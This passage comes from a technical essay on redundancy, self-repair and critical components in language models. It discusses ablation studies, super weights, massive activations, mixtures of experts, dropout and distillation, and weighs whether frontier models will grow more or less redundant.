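Pruning half the heads gave a less consistent result. For some tests, Gupta and colleagues searched for "unlucky" selections that included as many of the ten main copying heads as possible. In these tests, repair declined with model size but stayed positive on average. With ordinary random selections, repair varied around zero and showed no clear trend. Pruning half the heads also removes some that would have responded, so fewer remain to make the repair.

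The OPT results are only a partial check, because Gupta and colleagues don't report the final harm at a deficit of 0.5 logits, where released suppression restored less in the larger models. They do report it for the 4-bit test, where 41% of the lost contribution reached the output in OPT-125M and 98% in OPT-6.7B.

The study covers only one task, with sentences from 30 templates, and uses one training run for each model size. Its error bars therefore show variation between sentences, not between separately trained models of the same size. Chance differences between runs could matter a good deal, because there are only six models and the results change suddenly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, though they removed whole layers and used factual questions. Weak repair is therefore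 not a general property of models of that size.

The largest Pythia model has about 29 times as many parameters as the smallest but was trained on the same amount of text, so it saw about 1/29 as many tokens per parameter. If having more parameters than the data requires generally led to more self-repair, the largest model should have shown the most.

### Why a larger model can lose less and repair less

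When Frantar and Alistarh removed half of the weights and adjusted the rest, perplexity rose by 33% in OPT-125M and by only 6% in OPT-6.7B. In Gupta and colleagues' 4-bit test of the same two models, however, OPT-125M made up for more of its damage than OPT-6.7B did.

A large model can do better under pruning than a small one even if it repairs almost none of the loss, because the final harm depends on both how much contribution is lost and how much of it the network restores. Suppose pruning removes 1.0 logit of contribution from the small model and 0.2 from the large one. If 41% and 98% of these losses reach the output, as in the 4-bit test, the lead falls by 0.41 logits in the small model and 0.20 in the large one.

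How widely a contribution is spread across components is separate from both self-repair and tolerance to pruning. If ten components each contribute weakly to an answer, the answer can survive the removal of some of them without any self-repair, because the others don't have to change their outputs. A component with a perfect backup shows complete self-repair, even though only one component makes the contribution at any one time. A model with many idle components can withstand heavy pruning without either arrangement.

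Tolerance of pruning, the spread of contributions and self-repair therefore don't necessarily rise or fall together as models grow. On this task, the Pythia model that repaired itself least also had the most heads copying the name, so weaker self-repair in the larger models isn't evidence that fewer components produce the answer. Using the same criterion, Gupta and colleagues identified 27 copying heads in the 1-billion-parameter model and 389 in the 12-billion-parameter one. Part of that increase may reflect the larger model's greater total number of heads, and the trend isn't smooth, since the smallest model had 98 copying heads.

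## Large models that collapse when a few neurons or weights are removed

Deleting a few of the parts a large model needs most can make it collapse, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that large models are redundant throughout. Pruning methods try to avoid this by deleting the parts a model needs least. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the most critical parts of 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, setting three neurons to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to 22,400. When asked for the capital of France, the altered model produced a string of unrelated symbols.

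### How the search worked

Qin and colleagues gave each model a 30-token passage and added strong random noise to the numbers that represent its tokens. They did this 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then zeroed the top neuron, the top two, and so on, until perplexity on the passage rose at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons, depending on the model.

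In a control experiment, zeroing up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in three models with about 70 billion parameters raised perplexity only gradually. Ranking neurons by the size of their activations or gradients didn't find the critical ones either.

Without their critical neurons, the same three models scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks. Some of these were multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score more than zero. The models no longer produced usable answers, so the scores don't measure how much knowledge they retained.

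Perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B and by a factor of about 2,200 in Qwen2.5-72B, although the abstract mentions the larger figure alongside the 72-billion-parameter model. The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-32B, where zeroing 45 neurons raised perplexity from 7.4 to 101, and no set found by the search raised it a hundredfold. Either this model is more robust or the ranking missed its critical neurons.

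### What the paper counts as a neuron

Qin and colleagues report over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model, or about 63 parameters per neuron. An ordinary MLP neuron has thousands, because it has a weight for each number it reads from or writes to the residual stream. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers with 29,568 MLP neurons each, or about 2.4 million. The paper doesn't define its larger total, but Qin and colleagues must be counting something other than MLP neurons. Three neurons would still be a tiny share of 2.4 million.

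Most of the critical neurons are in the MLP's output matrix, which turns the activations of ordinary neurons into the numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. A "neuron" in this matrix is therefore probably one of those numbers. Earlier researchers had found such numbers that a model can't function without.

### Massive activations and super weights

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These massive activations always occur in the same two dimensions of the residual stream, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

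Sun and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear:

| Change to the massive activations in Llama 2 7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | too high to measure | 36.75% |
| Set to their average values | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. The last row is the most informative because it uses averages, which carry no information about the current text. Later layers need the large activations to stay large but get almost no information from them. In Li and Janson's terms, the damage from zeroing them is spoofing rather than deletion. Qin and colleagues only set values to zero or rescaled them, so their experiments can't show whether their critical neurons carry information.

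Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations back to individual weights. Deleting one weight from Llama-7B lowered its average accuracy from 70% to 35% and raised its perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211. Deleting 7,000 other very large weights, some larger than this one, lowered accuracy by only 1 point.

This "super weight" multiplies an already large activation and writes the result to the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B it writes to entry 2,533, one of the two entries where Sun and colleagues found massive activations. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight from Llama-7B but restored the massive activation, accuracy recovered only to 50%, so the weight must also affect accuracy in some other way.

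Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test. Deleting the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed caused a collapse in all five models they tried. In five other models, deleting the two largest weights they found in the MLP output matrices had no effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal, but the second test is weak evidence for that, because Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and the super weight in Llama-7B wasn't its largest weight.

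### What the critical parts do

One proposed role of these neurons or weights is to give attention a default target. An attention head's weights over the tokens it can attend to must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is relevant. If a head scores 99 irrelevant tokens at −6 and the first token at +1, the first token gets 92% of the attention. Without the first token, the head would spread its attention over the other 99 and write a mixture of irrelevant information to the residual stream.

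Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, starting in the layer after those activations appear. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Attention heads copy nearly the same information from them at every position, so it acts as a constant.

The massive activations also set the scale of the other numbers at their token. Before each layer, normalisation divides the token's numbers in the residual stream by their root mean square. If a token has 4,096 numbers, one of them 2,600 and the rest about 0.2, normalisation changes the large number to 64 and the others to about 0.005. If the large number were removed, the others would be about 1 after normalisation, which is 200 times larger.

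Normalisation shrinks the other values at a token with massive activations, so later layers read almost the same values there for any text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, therefore describe massive activations as implicit parameters. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer creates the massive activations and the 31st of 32 cancels them. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-and-text model built on a version of Llama 2, collapses when four neurons are removed. Two are in the second layer and two in the 31st, so they probably create and cancel the massive activations.

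Qin and colleagues' critical neurons behave in a similar way. They multiplied the activations of these neurons by different factors in two models and measured perplexity:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Reversing the signs of these neurons' activations did far less damage than removing the neurons. If the neurons contributed directly to the scores of particular answers, reversing their signs would have changed the score by twice as much as removing them. Both models seem to depend much more on the size of these activations than on their sign, which fits a role in setting scale.

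Qin and colleagues argue that the critical neurons aren't merely outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That result rules out rounding errors as the cause, but the neurons' activations could still be unusually large.

### A hundred votes and one shared factor

A model can depend completely on such a part and still spread each answer over many components. Suppose that a hundred components each contribute a vote of 0.05 to the right answer's lead, and that one further component supplies a factor g that multiplies their sum:

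lead = g · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀₀)

At g's normal value of 1, the lead is 5 logits. Removing any one component's contribution lowers the lead to 4.95, and removing any fifty lowers it to 2.5, so the answer stays the same in both cases. Setting g to zero removes the whole lead, and would do so for every other question, no matter how many components contributed to the answer.

The model needs the factor g to answer correctly, but g doesn't explain why it gave this answer rather than another. To test which role a component plays, we can replace its output with its output on a question that has a different answer. This changes the lead if the component contributes votes, but not if it supplies g, because g is 1 for both questions. In a similar test, Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to their averages, and the model performed about as well as before.

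These collapses refute the claim that no single part of a large model is necessary. They are compatible with a particular answer coming from many small contributions, and the evidence for such contributions on the name task still stands. An answer with more contributions than it needs can survive losing some of them, but not losing something they all depend on.

### Critical parts can have duplicates

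In two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues zeroed every combination of the four critical neurons they had found. The results for Llama-3.2-1B were:

| Critical neurons zeroed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

Any one of the four neurons was enough to prevent a collapse, so they look more like duplicates or backups than parts that depend on each other. Measured by the logarithm of perplexity, removing all four did about 126 times as much damage as the four single removals added together. The paper describes them as a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends on the others, but then removing one should have broken the circuit.

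This may also help explain why Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect in the models where they deleted only two weights. Two of those were versions of the same Llama models, in which removing any two of the four critical neurons does little harm.

It isn't clear whether dropout would add more duplicates of this kind. It should if the copying argument holds, because dropping the only copy of a shared factor would ruin every output. GPT-2 has massive activations even though OpenAI trained it with dropout, so dropout doesn't stop them from forming. Qin and colleagues propose testing whether dropout makes models depend less on critical neurons, but haven't done so.

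Sun, Chen and colleagues trained models with explicit constants added to the attention mechanism, and these models didn't form massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that training can suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making language modelling worse. Large models therefore don't need massive activations to perform well. However, a model trained with explicit constants might still collapse if someone deleted the constants.

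### Random and targeted removal

Random removal mostly shows how much a typical component matters. In the example with 101 components, removing ten at random leaves the shared factor in place about 90% of the time, and the lead then falls only to 4.5. In a model with 2.4 million neurons, three of which are critical, removing 1,000 at random would include all three less than once in ten billion trials. Random removal can therefore appear to do little damage to a model that would collapse if three particular neurons were removed.

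Random trials do sometimes remove critical parts when those parts make up a larger share of what is being removed. In each of 100 trials, Qin and colleagues removed 1,000 random units from one kind of MLP matrix in Llama-3.2-1B. Perplexity rose from 18 to an average of 113, with a standard deviation of 191. This wide spread suggests that a few trials accounted for most of the increase.

Pruning deliberately keeps the parts of a model that seem important. A method like Wanda scores each weight by its size and the strength of its input, so it should keep a super weight, which is large and has a very strong input. A large model can therefore still work after pruning removes half of its weights, but collapse if someone deletes a single super weight.

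### Whether larger models have more critical parts

The number of critical neurons shows no steady trend with size. Qwen2.5 is the best family for checking this, because Qin and colleagues tested seven sizes:

| Parameters | Critical neurons | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3 | 18.2 | 1,760,000 |
| 1.5 billion | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| 3 billion | 5 | 11.2 | 3,340 |
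| 7 billion | 10 | 9.8 | 96,400 |
| 14 billion | 4 | 7.7 | 2,390 |
| 32 billion | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| 72 billion | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

In Llama 3 models, the number rose slightly, from 4 at 1 billion parameters to 7 at 70 billion. These counts are rough because the search removes neurons in order of rank, so a count includes any harmless neurons ranked above a critical one.

Super weights are similarly few in models of every size. Yu and colleagues list one for Llama-7B, two for Llama-13B and three for Llama-30B, but six for Phi-3-mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters.

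The largest model tested in this way, DeepSeek-R1, is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), Su, Li and colleagues found that ten of its 15,677 experts were critical. Removing them lowered the model's average score on five difficult tests from 75.6 to 1.8, while removing random experts left it at 75.5. The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B had three critical experts out of 6,144, and removing them eliminated its massive activations.

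An expert contains many weights, so a model can depend on an expert without depending on any single weight in it. In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) describes deleting suspected super weights from several mixture-of-experts models. Only the Qwen3 model stopped producing coherent text, and its super weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Most of these models were trained to share work evenly among experts, which Wesel suggests may prevent super weights, but he hasn't tested this.

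Critical parts make up a smaller share of larger models, mainly because the total number of parts grows while the number of critical ones stays small. Qwen2.5-72B has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest model in its family, but the search found three critical neurons in each. The falling share therefore doesn't show that computation is more concentrated in larger models.

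## Whether redundancy will grow or shrink in frontier models

Most of the models in these experiments are much smaller than frontier models, the most capable models of 2026, and were trained somewhat differently. The companies behind the largest closed models mostly don't publish how they design or train them. The best available evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and from small models that researchers train to test one choice at a time.

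### More parameters, but a smaller share for each token

Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, is a mixture of experts, like DeepSeek-R1. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion (5.0%) are active on any one token. Mistral AI had listed 49 billion (4.7%) for the preview version in October. The previous model, Mistral Large 3, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion (6.1%) are active, according to NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. From Mistral Large 3 to Mistral Large 4, total parameters grew by 56% and active parameters by only 27%.

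Each token goes to four of 128 experts and to one shared expert that processes every token, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports from the model's documentation. If all 128 experts are the same size, we can estimate where the parameters are. Let S be the number that every token uses and E the number in the 128 experts:

S + E = 1,050 billion

S + E/32 = 52 billion

This gives about 1,030 billion for E and 20 billion for S. So 98% of the model is in experts, most of which it doesn't use for any given token. These experts aren't idle components in the sense used so far, because the model uses them for other tokens.

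The clone experiments suggest that making a model larger increases redundancy only if the model grows faster than what it has to learn. We can therefore infer little about Mistral Large 4's redundancy from its size alone.

### Training tokens per parameter

The number of training tokens per parameter is one rough measure of how much a model has to learn. If the capacity argument is right, a higher number should leave less surplus capacity. Consistent with this, Wang and Tu's translation models had fewer removable sub-layers when trained on more data.

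In a mixture of experts, the number of training tokens per parameter depends on which parameters we count. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on about 20 tokens per active parameter, a common rule of thumb. Their largest model had 1 billion active parameters and 8.5 billion in total, so it was trained on about 2.4 tokens per total parameter. By the same rule, a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would be trained on about 1 trillion tokens, or about one per total parameter. Reaching 20 per total parameter would take 21 trillion tokens.

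Companies can therefore train on more tokens per active parameter while the number per total parameter stays flat or falls. Training on more tokens per active parameter should reduce redundancy in the parts of the model that every token uses, while the flat or falling number per total parameter should leave more room for redundancy among the experts.

Self-repair may not follow the same pattern. The smaller Pythia models were trained on many more tokens per parameter than the larger ones, yet they repaired more of the damage on the name task. More training per parameter might leave fewer spare components but still produce components that respond strongly to each other.

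### Pretraining without dropout

Dropout has become less common in language models. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) lists a rate of 0.3 for the original transformer and 0.1 for BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and notes that LLaMA's developers report none. The paper's tests on BERT and Pythia models favoured leaving dropout out when a model sees each text only once.

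The dropout penalty is proportional to p/(1−p), which is 0.43 at a rate of 0.3, 0.11 at 0.1 and zero without dropout. Lowering the rate from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore removed most of the pressure to spread contributions, before developers stopped using dropout. Removing the remaining dropout should reduce redundancy a little, but it won't eliminate self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues found in a model trained without dropout.

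### Repeated text could bring dropout back

The case against dropout depends on having enough new text, and developers are running short of it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift to plentiful compute and scarce data, in which models have to train on the same text many times. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that training for several passes is already common, particularly on high-quality text.

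Jha and colleagues measured the effect of repeating training data. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed and repeated smaller and smaller sets of unique text. A model with 80 million active parameters trained on 1.6 billion tokens, so at 32 repetitions it saw only 50 million different tokens. They compared mixtures of experts with dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

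Dense models got slightly worse at predicting new text at 8 repetitions and much worse beyond 64. Mixture-of-experts models began to get worse at 4. They predicted new text better than dense models up to 16 repetitions but worse at 32. How much worse a model got depended mainly on its total parameters, which suggests that the experts give a model more capacity to memorise.

Dropout greatly reduced this damage. With a high enough dropout rate, mixtures of experts did better than dense models even at 64 repetitions, though no method fully made up for the missing text. At low repetition, high dropout made the models worse, as Liu and colleagues would expect.

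Jha and colleagues also removed experts from the trained models by zeroing one expert's output at a time. They call the resulting rise in loss on new text the knockout cost. In models with 200 million active parameters, dropout lowered the median knockout cost at every repetition rate. This is unusually direct evidence about dropout in language models, because the models compared differed only in the amount of dropout. Jha and colleagues suggest that dropout removes dependence on any single expert by making the network represent features in several ways.

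Smaller logits could also explain the result. Dropout tends to make a model less confident, and if all its logits are smaller, removing an expert changes them by less. Zeroing pairs or larger groups of experts would help show whether other experts had compensated for the one removed.

Repetition without dropout had the opposite effect. Going from 1 to 32 repetitions multiplied the damage from knockouts by 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by 2.3 in models with 128. The 50 million unique tokens contain less to learn than 1.6 billion, but the models may have used the freed capacity to memorise the text. Loss on the training text fell towards zero at high repetition, and in the image experiments, networks that memorised their labels were also less robust to removals. Overconfidence may contribute too, since larger logits make any removal more damaging.

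A shortage of training text reduces redundancy if companies simply repeat the text they have, but probably increases it if they also add dropout to make repetition work. Which happens depends on how often they repeat the text, because dropout isn't worth using at up to about four repetitions. Companies also mix repeated text with text that the model sees only once. Jha and colleagues tested two such mixtures, and in one of them the new text reduced the harm from repetition.

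The kind of noise also matters. Jha and colleagues randomly zeroed the outputs of selected experts during training, which worked about as well as dropout. If a token uses four experts and each is zeroed with probability 0.1, at least one is zeroed for about 34% of tokens in every layer. Training would then directly reward experts that can compensate for each other's absence.

Other methods put the noise into the text instead. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) describes training that splits the same text into tokens differently on each pass. In models with 45 million parameters, this raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte with one pass and 0.010 with four, but lowered it by 0.022 with eight and 0.154 with sixteen. This noise becomes useful at about the same number of repetitions as dropout, but it never removes a component, so there is no obvious reason it would make the network develop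 backups. If companies choose it over dropout, a shortage of text won't necessarily make their models more redundant.

### Mixtures of experts

Mixtures of experts could increase or decrease redundancy. Only a few experts act on a token, so each might matter more. But two experts that never act on the same token may have to learn the same things.

The second possibility follows partly from load balancing. The router, which chooses the experts for each token, is usually trained to give all experts similar amounts of work. With 128 experts and four per token, an equal share is 3.125% of tokens. Suppose half of all tokens need some basic piece of grammar. At least 16 experts must then be able to supply it, because 16 × 3.125% is 50%. A shared expert, which processes every token, reduces this duplication by supplying the grammar itself.

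These copies can protect the model only if the router sends tokens to them. If we zero an expert's output, the token still goes to the same experts and loses one contribution. If we instead remove the expert from the router's options, the token goes to the next-best expert, which may hold a copy of the missing knowledge. Removing the expert is therefore much more likely to reveal a backup than zeroing its output.

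Averaging over all tokens can also hide the importance of an expert. If removing it raises the loss by 0.5 on the 3.1% of tokens it processes, the average loss rises by only 0.016. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem with accuracy over hundreds of classes. Averaging also helps explain why Jha and colleagues found that, when no text was repeated, removing an expert raised the loss less in models with more experts. Going from 16 experts to 128, with four active in both cases, reduces each expert's share of tokens from 25% to 3.1%, so the average increase in loss would fall to an eighth even if every expert mattered just as much to the tokens it processed.

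*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) avoids this problem by removing only experts that are active on the token being tested. In OLMoE, an open model that uses eight experts per token, the experimenters removed the most heavily weighted experts in one layer at a time and measured the average rise in loss over 500 token positions.

| Removal in one layer of OLMoE | Rise in loss | Equivalent rise in perplexity |
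|---|---|---|
| Seven of eight active experts, tested layers from 0 to 9 | under 0.083 | under 9% |
| Two of eight, layer 15 | 0.155 | 17% |
| Seven of eight, layer 15 | 0.431 | 54% |

The earlier layers look highly redundant because the damage was concentrated in late layers, but there are at least two other explanations for that pattern. Removing one expert in layer 15, the last layer, displaced the residual stream 41 times as far as removing one in layer 0, so each early expert may contribute little. Later layers can also compensate for damage in an early layer, whereas almost nothing follows the last one. Contribution size can't be the whole explanation, because a Qwen model showed a similar increase in displacement without the same concentration of damage in late layers. The experiment also leaves all the other layers intact, so it doesn't show that the model could run on one expert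 per layer.

*MoE Lens* (2026) comes closer to that stronger claim. It reports that in DeepSeekMoE, another open model, a single expert can approximate the representation that all the selected experts produce together. The clones in the image networks were random groups of units, but this expert may be the one with most of the weight, in which case the others contribute little. We would need to know whether the second or third expert could also approximate that representation alone.

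*Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) notes that a few experts often receive a large share of the tokens, which makes the rarely chosen ones candidates for pruning. Because some of these experts are nearly idle across all of a model's input, removing them without hurting performance is poor evidence that other experts do the same work.

The number of experts probably matters too. *MoE Lens* cites earlier work in which models with relatively few experts had several that covered the same mix of unrelated concepts, while a model with far more experts had some for single subjects such as chemical compounds. Not all current designs are moving towards more experts, though. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* also lists 128 experts with four active per token, although Mistral Large 4 has about nine times as many parameters.

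Experts may be the wrong components to count. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that neurons keep reorganising during pretraining even when the expert-level pattern looks stable, and that neurons useful for a subject are spread across several experts. Two experts could therefore share a few duplicated neurons but otherwise differ. Removing either expert would then do damage, so a test on whole experts would miss the duplication.

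### Low precision

Companies increasingly use quantization, which saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits. NVIDIA describes the instruction-trained version of Mistral Large 3 as using an 8-bit format. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, and a 4-bit number at most 16.

Storing weights in fewer bits reduces how much information a given number of them can hold. If a model is already short of capacity, this should discourage duplicates, for the same reason that a shortage of units does. But rounding also introduces errors, and spreading a contribution across components reduces the effect of those errors. If one component contributes 1.0 with an error of 10%, the error is 0.1. If ten components contribute 0.1 each with independent errors of 10%, the combined error is typically about 0.03. Training that includes the rounding might therefore favour many small contributions over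 one large one.

Rounding a model after training can't create either effect, because the model is no longer learning. It only shows how much error the existing components can absorb. In Gupta and colleagues' 4-bit test, the larger Pythia models compensated for less of the rounding damage than the smaller ones did, but these models had trained at ordinary precision. I expect low-precision training to reduce pure duplication slightly, and I'm unsure how it would affect votes, but I base this on arithmetic alone.

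### Holding most weights at zero

OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried a much more drastic restriction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

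Every copy of a unit needs its own incoming and outgoing weights, so a tight limit on the number of weights leaves less room for copies. It also makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many units, since each unit can have only a few connections.

Gao and colleagues tested whether this worked by searching for the smallest set of components that could do each of 20 simple tasks, with all other components fixed at their average values. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model needed only two MLP neurons and one attention head for this, with nine connections in total. Across tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

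Finding a small circuit doesn't rule out redundancy, because the search would leave out any duplicate the task didn't require. Removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact is a more informative test. When Gao and colleagues did this, performance became much worse, so the rest of the network held no adequate backup. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main name-copying heads reduced the right name's lead only slightly. The two tests aren't quite equivalent, because Gao and colleagues' circuits include every step of a task, while the name-copying heads perform only the last one. Removing every step makes a backup less likely to survive.

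Some redundancy remained even in weight-sparse transformers. In a circuit that counts brackets, Gao and colleagues merged a few components that seemed to do the same thing, keeping one and rescaling it to replace the others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) nevertheless reports that many of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

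A wider model need not be more redundant. When Gao and colleagues widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. The extra units let the model represent different concepts more separately, while the limit on nonzero weights prevented it from using those units for copies.

Of all these choices, weight sparsity pushes most clearly towards less redundancy, but it's the least likely to affect frontier models. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to reach the frontier.

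### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared GPT-2 small with its student DistilGPT2, which has six layers instead of 12. The models had to continue a number sequence embedded in a series of short sentences. The paper measured performance as the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the sequence.

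Haskins and Adams found heads with matching roles in the teacher and the student and ablated each one. The percentages are theirs. The figures in logits are calculated from those percentages and the intact models' leads, which were 6.11 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student.

| Role of the head | Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Teacher, in logits | Student, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | 33% | 88% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
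| Moves them to the last token | 42% | 73% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Finds the next number | 35% | 78% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The student lost more than the teacher in all three cases, even in logits. The gap looks much larger in percentages because the student started with a smaller lead. The student also seems to have merged two of the teacher's MLPs into one, as we would expect if distillation removes overlapping work.

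Averaged over all components, ablation did 4.0 times as much damage in the student as in the teacher. The ratio was 2.7 for BERT and its student, and 2.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-billion-parameter student. In the Llama pair, the student's lead before ablation was slightly larger than the teacher's, so a weaker starting point can't explain the difference there.

Size might explain much of DistilGPT2's fragility, however, because each component does a larger share of the work when there are fewer of them. DistilGPT2 has half as many layers as its teacher, so we would expect a ratio of about two from size alone. Haskins and Adams themselves attribute the fragility to the lower number of parameters. Separating the effect of size from that of distillation would require a model of the same size as DistilGPT2, trained on ordinary text without a teacher.

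Distillation therefore probably makes the smaller models in a company's range less redundant than the largest one, but we can't yet say that learning from a teacher causes this. Distillation should have little effect on a frontier model that had no larger teacher.

### Mixing different kinds of layer

Some recent models also replace part of their ordinary attention with faster mechanisms. Qwen3.5-0.8B, for example, uses ordinary attention in six of its 24 layers and linear attention in the other 18. When two kinds of layer do related work, each might be able to compensate for the loss of the other.

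In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed six layers at random from each of two models with the same number of layers. Perplexity rose about 5,400-fold in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model, and 641,000-fold in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer. Both models had stopped working, so the smaller rise in the hybrid is only weak evidence that it has more redundancy.

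The average is also unreliable. One of the five trials on the mixed model removed its first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. Six random layers out of 24 include the first one a quarter of the time, so the average depends heavily on chance. Even 350 is 46 times the intact model's perplexity. At most, this suggests that individual early layers can be critical in the newer design too.

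### The best case on each side

One argument that redundancy will grow is that the supply of unique text may not keep pace with parameter counts. If total parameters grow by 56% with each new model, as they did from Mistral Large 3 to Mistral Large 4, and the amount of unique text stays the same, unique tokens per parameter fall by 36% each time, to about a quarter of the original ratio after three steps. Models would then have a growing surplus of parameters, which would be used for memorising if they were trained on repeated text without some form of noise. Dropout and expert masking already work well against this in small models, and both encourage redundancy by training components to compensate for missing ones. Load balancing also adds redundancy by making many experts learn the same common skills.

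One reason to expect less redundancy is that a component that duplicates another takes up memory and compute that could go towards learning something new, and companies have strong reasons to avoid that. They gave up dropout because it made their models worse, and when text is scarce, they can vary the input or generate new text instead of bringing dropout back. In the small mixtures of experts, training on repeated data made individual experts harder to replace. Self-repair declined in the larger Pythia models, which suggests that size alone doesn't restore the redundancy these choices remove, although that evidence comes from one task.

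I find the second case somewhat stronger for the next few models, because dropout helps only at repetition rates that companies have good reason to avoid. The first becomes stronger if companies can no longer avoid those rates. Both could be right in mixtures of experts. Sixteen experts might encode the same grammar, while each of the four that process a particular token supplies something that no other active component can.
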